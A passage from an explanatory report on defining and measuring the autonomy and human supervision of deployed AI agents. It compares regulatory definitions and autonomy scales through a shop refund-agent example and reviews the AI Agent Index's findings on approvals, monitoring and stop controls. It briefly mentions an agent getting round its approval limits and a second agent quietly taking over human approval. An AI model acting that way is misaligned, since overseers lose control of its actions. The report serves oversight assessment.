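# Autonomy and human supervision in deployed generative AI: how they are defined and measured

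## What counts as autonomy in a deployed system

Generative AI systems produce text, images or code in response to a request. Many now also run programs, send messages and change records in databases. An AI agent is a system that is built on a generative model and can take such actions through tools. Its autonomy is the degree to which it operates without human direction or involvement. Supervision is any human activity that can change or stop what the system does, whether a person approves actions beforehand, monitors them, interrupts them or reviews them later.

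Autonomy and human supervision vary a great deal between deployments, even of the same model. A deployment is a system in real use, together with its tools, permissions, interface and users. One programmer confirms every file edit, while another turns on auto-approve, a setting that lets an agent act without a person's consent to each action, and leaves the agent unattended. Judging either arrangement requires measuring how much the system does alone, but the people who publish such measures disagree about what they are measuring.

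### How a text generator becomes an agent

A language model takes in text and returns text. It can write "refund order 4417", and nothing happens in anybody's accounts. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, describe the software that developers put around the model to change this. A harness turns the model's output into an action and feeds the outcome back as new input. A scaffold gives the model access to particular tools and services, such as a memory or a web browser. With both in place the model can plan a step, act, observe the result and go round again. ("Plan" is shorthand for a pattern in the output, as Reid and colleagues caution, and implies nothing like human thought.)

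In an invented example, a shop's agent reads customer emails, looks up orders, writes replies and issues refunds. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked. The harness passes the email to the model, which returns a tool call (one use of one tool) to look up the order. The harness runs the lookup and returns the result, a 38-dollar kettle delivered four days ago. The model then returns two more tool calls, one to issue the refund and one to send the reply. With the same model, the harness would have held a refund for a 240-dollar coffee machine until an employee approved it, because the shop requires approval above 100 dollars. Reid and colleagues call such a hold an approval checkpoint and treat it as one of the things that govern an agent's autonomy.

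Reid and colleagues define an agent by its loop and treat a system without one as only a workflow or a prompt. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) find no standard definition and contrast two from leading developers. OpenAI's is based on accomplishing tasks independently, and Anthropic's on models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), also distinguishes an AI agent from "agentic AI", a term it generally reserves for several coordinated agents that pursue complex goals over long periods. The broad, tool-based definition has a practical advantage over all of these because an outsider can check whether a system has tools.

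### Capability, agency and automation

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) argues that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability. Capability is what a system can do well, and developers usually measure it with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action. Even a mediocre agent can run alone on simple, well-scoped work.

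Agency is the range of purposeful actions a system can take, which depends on its tools and access. If the shop connects its agent to the warehouse system, the agent gains agency, but its 100-dollar limit stays the same. Raising that limit to 500 dollars would give it more autonomy with the same tools. Feng and colleagues separate agency from autonomy because they see them as distinct ways to govern an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent agents, instead treats autonomy as one of four ingredients of agency, alongside goal complexity, interaction with the environment and generality. So an author who calls a product "highly agentic" may mean that it has many tools, few human checks, or both.

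Automation, the oldest and widest of these ideas, means that a machine, such as a dishwasher, does something a person would otherwise do. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024) reports that the international standard ISO/IEC 22989 grades automation in six steps from none to full, and reserves the word "autonomy" for a system "capable of modifying its intended domain of use or goal" without outside intervention, control or oversight. By that definition, the refund agent has no autonomy, since the shop fixed its domain. The definition is too strict to be much use for comparing deployed products. Gipiškis and colleagues instead describe autonomy as an ability to carry out long sequences of actions without needing supervision, and Lassiter and Bent describe it as a capacity to operate without external guidance. Both describe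 what a system could do, which brings autonomy back very close to capability.

### Five definitions, word by word

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as how far an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement". Because autonomy is defined as a design choice made by the developer, an assessor can look for it before anyone has used the product. "Involvement" covers everything from direct control to light supervision, and they grade it by five roles that a user can play, from operator to observer. By "user" they mean whoever issues the initial request, human or AI, which makes the definition awkward to apply to the shop. The customer's email starts the agent, so the customer is arguably the user, and the employee who approves the coffee-machine refund is not. On a literal reading, then, her approval does not lower the agent's autonomy. Treating the shop as the user, with a standing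 request to handle refunds, avoids this problem and seems closer to the spirit of the framework. But assessors have to make that adjustment themselves, and two of them might make it differently.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the developer of the Claude models, defines autonomy as "the degree to which an agent operates independently of human direction and oversight". This definition concerns how an agent operates, whereas Feng and colleagues' concerns how it is "designed to operate". The study calls autonomy an emergent characteristic of a deployment, shaped by the model's behaviour, the user's way of overseeing it and the product's design. It follows that one can state the autonomy only of a model in a particular product with a particular set of users. The definition is informal, as Anthropic admits, and it combines direction and oversight, which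 can vary separately. A person can give exact instructions and then not watch, or give a vague goal and watch every step. It is not obvious which of these agents operates more independently.

Staufer and colleagues use "autonomy" for "technical automation without human-in-the-loop rather than independent volition". They mean to deny that software has a will of its own. As a definition, the phrase would make autonomy a yes-or-no matter and exclude any agent that waits for approvals. But the catalogue requires only intermediate autonomy, at a level where user and agent plan and carry out the work together, so this entry criterion is the better guide to what the catalogue contains.

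The legal definitions use autonomy to help settle what software counts as AI. In the OECD's *What is AI?* autonomy is "the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement" once people have delegated a process to it. Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, covers machine-based systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", and a recital explains the phrase as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement" together with some capability to operate without human intervention. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude only systems that work solely under full manual involvement. A system that needs a person to type in every input still meets the autonomy condition if it generates an output that no human controlled or exactly specified.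 Practically every generative AI product meets this condition, so it cannot separate a closely supervised agent from one that nobody watches.

A more useful distinction is between two of the outputs that the Act lists, recommendations and decisions. The European Commission reads a decision as a fully automated outcome, and says that a recommendation becomes a decision when it takes effect automatically. On this reading, the kettle refund was a decision from the start, while the coffee-machine refund is a recommendation until the employee approves it.

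The OECD's earlier text also described systems that "operate with varying levels of autonomy". The OECD dropped the phrase when it revised the definition in 2023, because readers might think it referred to a single system whose autonomy changes over time, which was not the intended meaning. The EU text keeps the phrase. The unintended meaning fits agents well, since the refund agent's autonomy changes when the shop changes the limit. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven regulatory instruments and policy frameworks, argues more broadly that the frameworks leave safe harbours for the architectural decisions that determine whether an agentic system causes harm. An approval limit seems a fair example of such a decision, and the definition of an AI system does not take it into account.

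| Definition | Autonomy is a property of | Whose absence counts | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | The agent's design | The user, human or AI | Degree |
| Anthropic | The deployment in use | Any human who directs or oversees | Degree, defined informally |
| Staufer and colleagues | The product | A human in the loop | Yes or no in the definition, a minimum level in the entry criterion |
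| OECD | The system, after people delegate to it | Any human | Degree |
| AI Act, as the European Commission reads it | The system's design | Any human | Low threshold |

### Capacity, permission and use

These differences reflect three quantities that people tend to confuse when they measure autonomy. The capacity to work alone is what a system could complete without help if people allowed it to. Autonomy granted is what people or product settings permit it to do without asking. Autonomy exercised is what it did in use without human involvement. This division is original to this report, although most of its parts come from the sources above.

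Suppose the shop receives 200 refund requests in a month, 150 of them for 100 dollars or less. A tester replays all 200 with the approval limit switched off, and the agent reaches the right outcome in 190. Its settings allow it to handle the 150 small requests without asking. During the month, it passed 30 of those to an employee because something in the email was unclear, and finished the other 120 alone. The agent's "autonomy" is 95 per cent if the term means the share of requests it can handle correctly without the limit, 75 per cent if it means the share it is allowed to handle alone, and 60 per cent if it means the share it actually finished alone.

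Capacity, autonomy granted and autonomy exercised can differ. Autonomy exercised can fall well short of autonomy granted, as it did here, but it cannot exceed it unless the controls fail or the agent gets round them. Autonomy granted can exceed capacity. For example, a shop can remove the limit for an agent that gets every third case wrong. This gap ought to worry an assessor most, and it can exist even when measured capacity is high. If the ten failures in the replay were all small refunds, the limit would not catch them.

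Anthropic's study nearly separates the autonomy models exercise from the latitude people grant them, but then blurs the two. It concludes in one place that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise, and in another that people grant them less latitude than they can handle, which is a separate claim. Part of the evidence is the length of turns, where a turn is the stretch of work between an agent's start and its next stop. A turn may be short because the user interrupted, the model asked a question, or the job was done. Only an interruption clearly reflects a person holding the agent back.

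### In, on and out of the loop

Writers usually describe supervision by how involved the human is. Gipiškis and colleagues define three levels of involvement. With a human in the loop, a person influences most or all of the system's decisions for as long as it operates. With a human on the loop, a person supervises but does not usually have to intervene for the system to keep working. With a human out of the loop, a person rarely or never monitors the system or intervenes.

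The refund agent can operate with a human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. An employee decides every refund above 100 dollars, so she is in the loop for those. If she also watches a live list of smaller refunds and can cancel them, she is on the loop for those. When she goes home at six and the agent keeps running, she is out of the loop. Even during the day, "in the loop" would be wrong for the deployment as a whole, because she decided only 80 of the month's 200 cases (the 50 large refunds and the 30 that the agent passed to her). A vendor could still advertise "human in the loop" by pointing to the approval screen, so the label is informative only if the vendor states which actions it covers.

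Supervision in this sense is a human activity that takes place while the system is in use or afterwards. The OECD defines it more broadly, counting human supervision at any stage of a system's life, including design and data collection. Gipiškis and colleagues allow weaker AI systems and rule-based programs to act as supervisors. These automated supervisors may well prevent harm, but they do not put a person in a position to stop anything, so an assessor should record them separately, as safeguards.

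### Hard cases

A script that runs at two every morning and refunds each order the warehouse has marked "returned" is best classed as automation. It runs with no person present, but it has practically no autonomy because whoever wrote it settled every action in advance and left it no choices to make. If autonomy meant only running unattended, the script would score higher than any agent in the catalogue of Staufer and colleagues. Its lack of autonomy does not make it safe, since it could still empty the shop's bank account if the warehouse marked the wrong orders. The European Commission puts software that follows fixed, human-programmed rules outside the AI Act's definition of an AI system, mainly because it does not infer anything. Reid and colleagues partly disagree, and count rule-based automation systems as AI agents, though not as agents built on language models.

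Feng and colleagues describe an agent whose only tool is a calculator. It runs continuously in the background of an application, doing large volumes of sums that no user checks. They rate it low on agency and high on autonomy. Staufer and colleagues would leave it out of their catalogue, because it cannot change much in its environment and handles only one narrow kind of task. The two judgments are compatible, since a high autonomy rating is little guide to how much damage an agent can do. An assessor who wants to know that has to look at the agent's tools as well.

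Now suppose that the shop has no agent, only a chatbot, and that an employee copies each customer's email into it and pastes each answer into her reply. The chatbot has no tools, so it is not an agent, though it is clearly an AI system under the AI Act. The employee does by hand what a harness would do. Formally, she is in the loop for every message and the autonomy granted is zero. That description is accurate if she reads and corrects the answers, but if she has stopped reading them, the chatbot is in effect answering the shop's customers. No setting or log of tool calls would reveal this, so detecting it requires evidence about what she changes. None of the five definitions clearly settles this case, because each depends on human involvement and none specifies whether a person who only passes text along is involved.

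Logs are most likely to mislead a reader when an agent chooses to stop and ask. Suppose a customer wants a 60-dollar refund for a lamp that the order record shows as never shipped. The refund is within the limit, but the agent asks an employee anyway. This reduces the autonomy the agent exercises without changing the autonomy it was granted. With the 240-dollar coffee machine, the agent also stops and an employee decides, but the shop's rule caused the stop. A log that records only "paused for human" doesn't distinguish the two cases, so it also needs to record whether the harness or the model caused the stop.

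Anthropic describes a model that stops in this way as limiting its own autonomy, but acknowledges in a footnote that stopping to ask is in a sense a form of agency. Feng and colleagues treat their version, an agent with many tools that asks for feedback, as higher in agency and lower in autonomy than the calculator. Their definition leaves open how to distinguish an agent that chooses to stop from one built to stop. Anthropic trains its models to ask when a task is ambiguous, so a developer has designed the asking too, and the distinction is less clear than it appears in the logs. For the shop, the practical difference is reliability. The 100-dollar rule holds every large refund as long as the harness works, whereas the model asks about the lamp only if it notices that something is wrong.

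## Choosing a scale of autonomy

Autonomy comes in degrees, so an assessor needs a scale to record them. Researchers have proposed many scales, and they disagree about what the top level looks like and even about whether a given action should raise or lower a system's level. For example, when the refund agent stops to ask an employee about the lamp that never shipped, the stop counts towards a higher level on one scale and a lower level on another.

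### Scales for operators and drivers

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a firm's own AI agents by risk, traces the idea of levels to undersea work. In 1978 the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published ten levels of automation for people controlling underwater machines remotely. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides everything. At level 5 the computer carries out an action if the person approves it, and at level 7 it acts first and reports afterwards. The same agent can therefore work at different levels depending on the price of the item. The refund for the 240-dollar coffee machine is at level 5, and the refund for the 38-dollar kettle is at level 7 if it appears on the employee's live list.

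Sheridan later helped to refine the scale. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) was meant to give designers an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate and how far. It distinguishes four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. A designer can set each of them anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. For the kettle, all four are automatic. For the coffee machine, only selecting the action needs a person. This is more informative than "level 5" because it shows what the employee's approval leaves unchecked. If the agent has looked up the wrong order, she will be approving a refund on that order.

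It is less clear that such models predict what people do. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with him that the models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. So it is safest to read a level as the job a designer has assigned to a person, who may or may not do it.

The best-known levels of autonomy are those for cars, from the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE). Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) summarise all six in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*. Level 0 is no automation, and at level 1 a single system assists the driver. At level 2 the car combines several automated functions, but the driver must stay engaged. At level 3 the car does all the driving under certain conditions, with a driver ready to take over. At level 4 it needs no driver under specific conditions, and at level 5 it needs none anywhere. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025)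 point out in *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* that these levels depend on how bounded the environment is, who is responsible for the driving, and how far a human is the fallback.

By analogy, the refund agent is at level 4 for refunds of up to 100 dollars, because it can do the whole task within a stated boundary. The analogy is weaker for the fallback. A car at speed cannot leave a problem until morning, so it matters a great deal whether the driver is ready to take over. The refund agent can leave the request about the lamp in a queue overnight, although the customer has to wait. The distinction between levels 3 and 4 therefore hardly matters for the refund agent, although it is crucial for a car on a motorway.

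*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), by Mirsky, adapts the vehicle levels to artificial agents in general. L0 is equivalent to hard-coding a task, L4 is full autonomy that a human can override, and L5 is full autonomy in all conditions. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) applies this scale to language-model agents that send email, run commands and manage files, and places them at L2. They can carry out sub-tasks alone, but an L3 agent must also recognise when a situation exceeds its competence and hand control to a human, not just get stuck and wait.

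The refund agent passed 30 unclear requests to an employee in a month, which looks like L3 behaviour. To confirm this, an assessor would also have to know how many cases the agent should have passed on but did not.

### From tool to agent

The best-known autonomy levels for generative AI are part of a framework about something else. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, mainly want to grade progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. Alongside their capability levels they propose six levels of autonomy, which describe how a person and a system work together:

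- **Level 0, no AI.** The person does everything, for example by typing in a text editor.
- **Level 1, AI as a tool.** The person fully controls the task and uses AI for mundane parts of it, such as checking grammar.
- **Level 2, AI as a consultant.** The AI has a substantive role, but only when a person invokes it, for example to summarise a set of documents.
- **Level 3, AI as a collaborator.** Person and AI coordinate goals and tasks as equals. One example is a chess player who trains with a chess program.
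- **Level 4, AI as an expert.** The AI drives the interaction, and the person gives guidance and feedback or does sub-tasks.
- **Level 5, AI as an agent.** The AI is fully autonomous.

On this scale, a large refund is at level 4, since the agent handles the case except for one decision, which the employee makes. A small refund seems to be at level 5. The shop that has only a chatbot, with an employee who pastes emails into it, is at level 2.

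Morris and colleagues treat it as implicit in level 5 that a fully autonomous AI can act in line with people's intentions without continuous oversight, and consult them when appropriate. This makes level 5 partly a measure of success. As a result, the scale has no level for an agent that gets every third case wrong with no approval limit and nobody watching, which is the kind of deployment an assessor would most want to find. Such an agent fails the condition for level 5, and the lower levels don't fit because no person is guiding it or working with it.

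For each autonomy level, Morris and colleagues also estimate the AI performance that "unlocks" it and name typical risks. For example, they list over-trust as a risk for the consultant level and misalignment (AI pursuing something other than what people want) for the agent level. Like Feng and colleagues, they hold that capability does not determine the level.

### Autonomy beside three other dimensions

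Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also start from the vehicle levels, but they treat autonomy as only one of four dimensions of an AI agent, each graded from 0 to 5. They understand autonomy as a capacity to act without external direction or control. The other three dimensions are efficacy, the agent's ability to perceive and affect its environment; goal complexity, how complicated a goal it can pursue; and generality, the breadth of tasks it can do. In the table below, "principal" means whoever directs the agent, usually a person or group.

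| Grade | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Acts only as the principal dictates | Only observes | No goal | No task |
| 1 | Does one automated task, and the principal directly oversees the rest | Limited effects in a simulation | One goal, pursued directly | One specific task |
| 2 | Does a range of tasks while the principal stays engaged and ready to take over | Limited effects through human intermediaries, or substantial effects in a simulation | One goal, with a more complex sequence of actions | Closely related tasks |
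| 3 | Does most tasks alone but needs the principal's input for critical decisions | Limited physical effects, substantial effects through intermediaries, or near-full control of a simulation | A complex goal, split into subgoals | Several different domains |
| 4 | Does all tasks alone in certain circumstances, with oversight outside them | Substantial physical effects, or near-full control through intermediaries | Many subgoals that the agent must balance and sequence | Most human cognitive domains |
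| 5 | Does all tasks without oversight or control | Near-full control of a physical environment | Goals that the agent generates itself, without bounds | All human cognitive tasks |

The efficacy grades come from a matrix that combines the size of an agent's effects with the kind of environment it works in. For agents that do more than observe, the grade rises by one with each step in size (limited, substantial, near-full) and each step in environment (simulated, human-mediated, physical). An agent with limited effects in the physical world therefore gets the same grade as one with substantial effects whose output passes through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the matrix as a heuristic and suggest that speed, scale and reversibility might need to be added.

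The refund agent is hard to grade on both autonomy and efficacy. Its autonomy is 4 if the 100-dollar limit defines the circumstances in which it works alone, but 3 if refunds above 100 dollars are the critical decisions for which it needs input. Both descriptions are accurate. Its efficacy is unclear because it moves money without a human intermediary, so its environment is not "mediated", but it touches no physical objects. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, a model from 2024, a 3 for efficacy because it acts mainly through people but can also affect the world more directly through software. The refund agent has far fewer tools, so 2 seems about right, though 3 is defensible. I expect two careful assessors to produce different profiles even if they agree on all the facts.

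### Five roles for the user

Feng and colleagues avoid some of this by grading only the user's role. They illustrate the five levels with one imagined agent, changing only how the work is divided between it and the user. At every level, the agent has the same model, tools and computer, and receives the same request to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

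| Level and user's role | Who plans | Who acts | When the agent asks | What control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1, operator | The user | The user, with the agent's help on demand | Before any action the user did not request | Full control of the workflow |
| L2, collaborator | Both, and the user can edit the agent's plan | Both, often in parallel | Often, about progress and obstacles | Can change the agent's work or take it over at any time |
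| L3, consultant | The agent, with the user's comments | Mostly the agent | When it needs expertise, preferences or missing information | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may have no way to take over |
| L4, approver | The agent | The agent | When it fails, lacks credentials or reaches a consequential action | Can approve or reject, and can set conditions for approval beforehand |
| L5, observer | The agent | The agent | Never | Can read logs and press an emergency off-switch |

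The levels differ in what happens when the research runs into an obstacle, such as an article behind a paywall. At L1, the user is doing the research and deals with the paywall herself. At L2, the agent reports the paywall, and the user decides whether to get the article or skip it. At L3, the agent asks her for the login details, which only she has. At L4, the agent also asks for login details, but skips any articles it still can't access. At L5, the agent changes its plan and carries on, and the user could find out only from the logs.

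The line between L3 and L4 is finer. Before writing a report, an L3 agent might ask the user what she wants from it, whereas an L4 agent might propose a casual document in bullet points and ask her to confirm. Both agents stop for her input, but she can approve the L4 agent's proposal with a click, without the thought that the L3 agent's question invites. This is why Feng and colleagues raise meaningless rubber-stamping as an open problem for L4.

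An agent that issues a shop's refunds but needs approval for any above 100 dollars is at L4, because it works alone until it meets a condition that the user has set. L4 covers the small refunds as well as the large ones. If the shop raised the limit to 5,000 dollars, the agent would have far more autonomy but would still be at L4. The level changes with the size of the refund only if the assessor grades each kind of action separately. In that case the large refunds are at L4 and the small ones are close to L5. The small ones don't quite reach L5 because an L5 agent has no means of involving its user, and this agent can still ask for approval of a large refund.

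The scales place the two kinds of refund as follows.

| Scale | Refund up to 100 dollars | Refund above 100 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 7, acts and then reports | 5, acts if the employee approves |
| Parasuraman and colleagues | All four functions automatic | A person approves the selected action |
| SAE levels, by analogy | 4, the whole task under set conditions | Outside those conditions |
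| Mirsky | L3 if the agent reliably hands over unclear cases, otherwise L2 | No evidence for L3, since the shop's rule forces the handover |
| Morris and colleagues | 5, agent | 4, expert |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, autonomy only | 4 | 3 |
| Feng and colleagues | L4, close to L5 | L4 |

The same level number or name can mean different things on different scales. In the scheme of Morris and colleagues, a "consultant" is an AI that waits for a person to call on it. In the scheme of Feng and colleagues, the consultant is the person, and the agent does most of the work, so a vendor who advertises "consultant-level" autonomy could mean either.

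The scales differ more deeply in how they treat an agent that consults people. For Mirsky, the ability to hand over to a human at the right moment raises an agent from L2 to L3, and Morris and colleagues expect even a fully autonomous AI to consult people when it should. Feng and colleagues rank an agent that consults people below one that never does. These positions don't really contradict each other, since Mirsky's L3 depends on a competence and Feng and colleagues grade a division of labour. But converting a level from one scale to another will misrepresent whether the agent consults people.

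### What a single number hides

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's examples show how much a single autonomy level leaves out. They assign autonomy level 3 to both AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools. AlphaGo cannot affect anything outside its game, while Claude can operate a computer.

Many scales make this worse by combining several properties in a single set of levels. *From Prompts to Context* (2026) has three levels (tool, partner and autonomous agent) that are meant to reflect the AI's involvement, autonomy and influence together. The levels in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, rise as the user provides less input and as developers write less of the code. These two don't always change together. If the shop replaced a hand-written refund script with a model and had an employee approve every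 refund, developers would write less of the code but users would provide more input.

When an agent's properties are at different levels, the scale needs a rule for setting the overall level. *Empowering Biomedical Discovery with AI Agents* (2024) uses the lowest. An agent with level 3 abilities in running experiments, but only level 2 in reasoning and in forming hypotheses, counts as level 2. This is sensible for deciding whether to call an agent a level 3 scientist. It would be a poor rule for safety, because any damage would come from the laboratory equipment, which the agent operates better than its level suggests.

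Feng and colleagues partly answer this by keeping agency out of the scale. I think this is right, and it handles the AlphaGo case, but it doesn't address differences within autonomy itself. Cihon and colleagues ask whether an agent that needs approval after every mouse click is more or less autonomous than one that needs approval only after trying several search tools. They leave the question open, but suggest that the answer may depend on which actions come before the approval.

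The level of autonomy can also differ between planning and acting. Suppose the shop writes forty pages of refund policy and the agent then applies them unattended. The user has done most of the planning, as at L1, and none of the work, as at L5. An average of L3 would describe neither correctly, so it is better to record the columns of the table separately than to assign a single level.

### Several levels in one product

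A product can operate at different levels of autonomy for different actions, users and times of day. Morris and colleagues accept that developers may deploy even an AGI at different autonomy levels in different circumstances. Feng and colleagues mostly assign each of their example products to one level. However, the certificates they propose would state the maximum level at which an agent may operate, so an agent could operate at a lower level in practice.

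A maximum level is useful for setting limits but gives little information about ordinary use. "At most L4" describes the month in which the refund agent finished 120 of 200 cases alone, but it would also describe a month in which the agent passed every case on. An average is no better, because the levels are only ranked, and nobody has shown that the step from L1 to L2 is as large as the step from L4 to L5. An assessor does better to list the kinds of action, give each its own level, and report how many cases fell under each. This takes only slightly longer, since most agents have few tools that matter, and the refund agent has one.

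### Whether higher is better

Almost all the people who design these scales reject the idea that a higher level means a better product, although the numbering can suggest it. Feng and colleagues say that more autonomy does not simply make an agent better, and that the risks of level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They allow exceptions for closed environments, such as simulations, and for work so complex that a user's involvement would introduce errors. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider full autonomy undesirable unless the system's effects are contained and its capabilities are both limited and robustly aligned with what people want. Mitchell and colleagues oppose developing fully autonomous agents.

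Morris and colleagues go furthest in defending the lowest level of the scale, "no AI". They argue that it will remain the right choice for some education, enjoyment, assessment and safety purposes, however good the technology gets. Even if fully self-driving cars were on sale, learner drivers and driving examiners would still need cars that do not drive themselves.

These replies make clear what the authors intend, but buyers may still read the numbers differently. The scale of Morris and colleagues is the easiest to misread, because its table pairs higher autonomy with more capable AI, so a high autonomy level looks like proof of competence. The scale of Feng and colleagues is harder to misread, since they treat autonomy as a choice and name their levels after what the user does. It probably helps to use the names without the numbers, because "you will be an observer" sounds less like a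 high rating than "level 5" does.

### When the user is another AI

The objection I find most serious applies in particular to Feng and colleagues' scale. They define the user as whoever makes the initial request, which may be another AI system. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot calls on an agent with specialised medical knowledge, which makes the chatbot that agent's user. If the medical agent consults the chatbot at every step, it has a low level of autonomy even though no human has checked anything.

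The same could happen in the shop if the owner set up a second agent to send cases to the refund agent and approve refunds above 100 dollars. The refund agent would still stop at the same limit and wait for its user's approval, so it would remain at L4, but its user would now be the second agent. An auditor who checked only the refund agent's level would miss that nobody at the shop sees refunds any more.

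Feng and colleagues deliberately allow the user to be an AI, so that their scale can describe systems of several agents. They note that a system made up only of L1 agents would stall, with every agent waiting for an operator, and that one made up only of L5 agents would be hard to steer or audit. But they do not say how to tell from a level whether a human is involved. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel have the same problem to a lesser extent, since they allow direction to come occasionally from another AI system. Morris and colleagues avoid it by writing "human" into their levels, but as a result say little about agents that supervise other agents.

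The simplest fix is to record who the user is and follow the chain of requests and approvals until it reaches a person. Even that may not be enough. Cihon and colleagues describe systems in which one agent talks to a human while it runs many others without direct human input. An assessor who checked only for the presence of a person would pass such a system, so the assessor also has to find out which decisions reach that person.

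### Matching the scale to the purpose

The five roles of Feng and colleagues are the best starting point for judging a deployment, because they describe what a person is supposed to do, which an assessor can check against the product's controls. *TrustX* uses them to sort a firm's agents by risk and requires stricter governance at higher levels. I would modify the scheme by assigning a role to each kind of action and naming the human who fills it. The risk rating should not depend on the role alone, since an approver of 38-dollar refunds and an approver of bank transfers are both at L4. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's efficacy dimension covers some of what the role leaves out, although its grades fit software agents badly.

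Their full profile is more useful to someone comparing very different systems, such as a regulator who has to assess both a self-driving car and a coding agent. They recommend reassessing each deployment regularly, because new tools can change its profile even when the model stays the same.

The four functions of Parasuraman and colleagues suit a designer who is still deciding what to automate. They would prompt the shop to ask whether the employee should check the order as well as the refund, a question none of the newer scales covers. The levels of Morris and colleagues suit discussion of what better models might make possible, but I would not use them for an audit. Mirsky's L3 is a useful test for one decision, whether to leave an agent running when everyone has gone home, because that decision depends on whether the agent hands over the cases it cannot handle.

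A usable record for the shop would show that the agent issues refunds of up to 100 dollars without approval, that an employee can cancel these from a live list until six o'clock and must approve anything larger, and that the agent has no access to the warehouse system. This record is much longer than "L4", but unlike that label, it would have to change if the owner raised the limit to 5,000 dollars.

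## Rating a product from its documents and code

Someone who works at the shop can ask what its refund limit is. Outsiders, such as a buyer comparing vendors or a regulator, usually have to rely on what the developer has published. They can read a product's documents, inspect its code if the developer releases it, or check which tools it offers. None of these methods involves running the system, so they cost little and carry no risk of issuing a refund by accident. An assessor can use them to learn a good deal about how much autonomy the system is granted, but almost nothing about how much it exercises, which has to be measured from usage records.

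### Public documents

Staufer and colleagues rated autonomy from documents for the 2025 AI Agent Index. They filled in 45 fields for each of its 30 agents. Five cover autonomy and control: the agent's autonomy level, the actions that need approval, how users can follow what it does, how they can stop it, and what usage statistics they receive.

Seven researchers reviewed documentation, websites, demos, papers and governance documents. Where possible they also opened accounts and explored the interface, but they ran no experiments. For open-source agents, they read the documentation but not the code. Each researcher covered particular fields for all 30 agents, so that one person applied the same standard to every agent. A second researcher reviewed every entry, and a language model with web search screened the entries for errors. The developers then had four weeks to send corrections. Only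 23 per cent replied, and four sent substantive comments.

The researchers resolved discrepancies in 37 of the 1,350 entries. This low figure is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems, because someone who reviews an existing entry will probably disagree with it less often than someone who fills in the same entry without seeing it.

The autonomy ratings use the five levels defined by Feng and colleagues, from L1, where the user operates the agent, to L5, where the user only observes.

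| Kind of agent | Number | Level | How it typically works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | 12 | L1 to L3 | Carries out one set of actions, then waits for the next prompt |
| Browser agent | 5 | L4 to L5 | Works through the whole task once prompted, with few chances to intervene |
| Enterprise agent, during design | 13 | L1 to L2 | A person sets its triggers, actions and limits, often with AI help |
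| Enterprise agent, once deployed | The same 13 | L3 to L5 | Often starts when something happens, such as the arrival of an email |

The two rows for enterprise agents matter most to a buyer. A manager who tries out such a product by designing an agent is involved at every step and may not realise the finished agent will start work whenever an email arrives.

These ranges have exceptions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can operate websites, are both in the chat category, but their individual ratings go up to L4. The categories are not quite settled either, since the paper discusses the product Browser Use as a browser agent but the AI Agent Index website lists it under enterprise. A product's own entry is therefore a better source for its level than the range for its category.

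Approval requirements tend to depend on the risk of the action. Three command-line agents ask for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands. Four browser agents ask only before high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Five of the 30 agents offer a "watch mode", which lets the user follow critical actions live.

Agents differ in how much they let users monitor. Ten show a detailed trace of their actions and the model's reasoning, and six show only a summary of the reasoning. Twelve either give no usage statistics or only notify users who reach a limit. For many enterprise agents, Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether customers can follow individual runs.

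For 20 of the 30 agents, the developer documents a way to pause or stop the agent. Four agents (Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n) run autonomously with no documented way to stop them, and the paper does not account for the other six. On some enterprise platforms, the only option is to stop every agent at once or withdraw the deployment, which a business would hesitate to do over a single suspicious action.

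### When the documents are missing

It may still be possible to stop those four agents. Staufer and colleagues write "None found" when they found no public information about a feature and "None" when they confirmed that it does not exist. They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries. A product marked "None found" may have a stop button that its developer never described, so a buyer should ask the vendor.

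The gaps are concentrated in safety and evaluation, where 135 of the 240 entries are empty. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, a page on its methods, 13 of the agents have frontier levels of autonomy, and the developers of only four disclose any safety evaluation of the agent itself. An outsider can therefore often tell from documents that an agent works alone, but not whether anyone has tested how safely it does so.

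Documents also go out of date. The ratings describe the products as of 31 December 2025, and a developer can change an approval setting quickly.

### The most capable configuration

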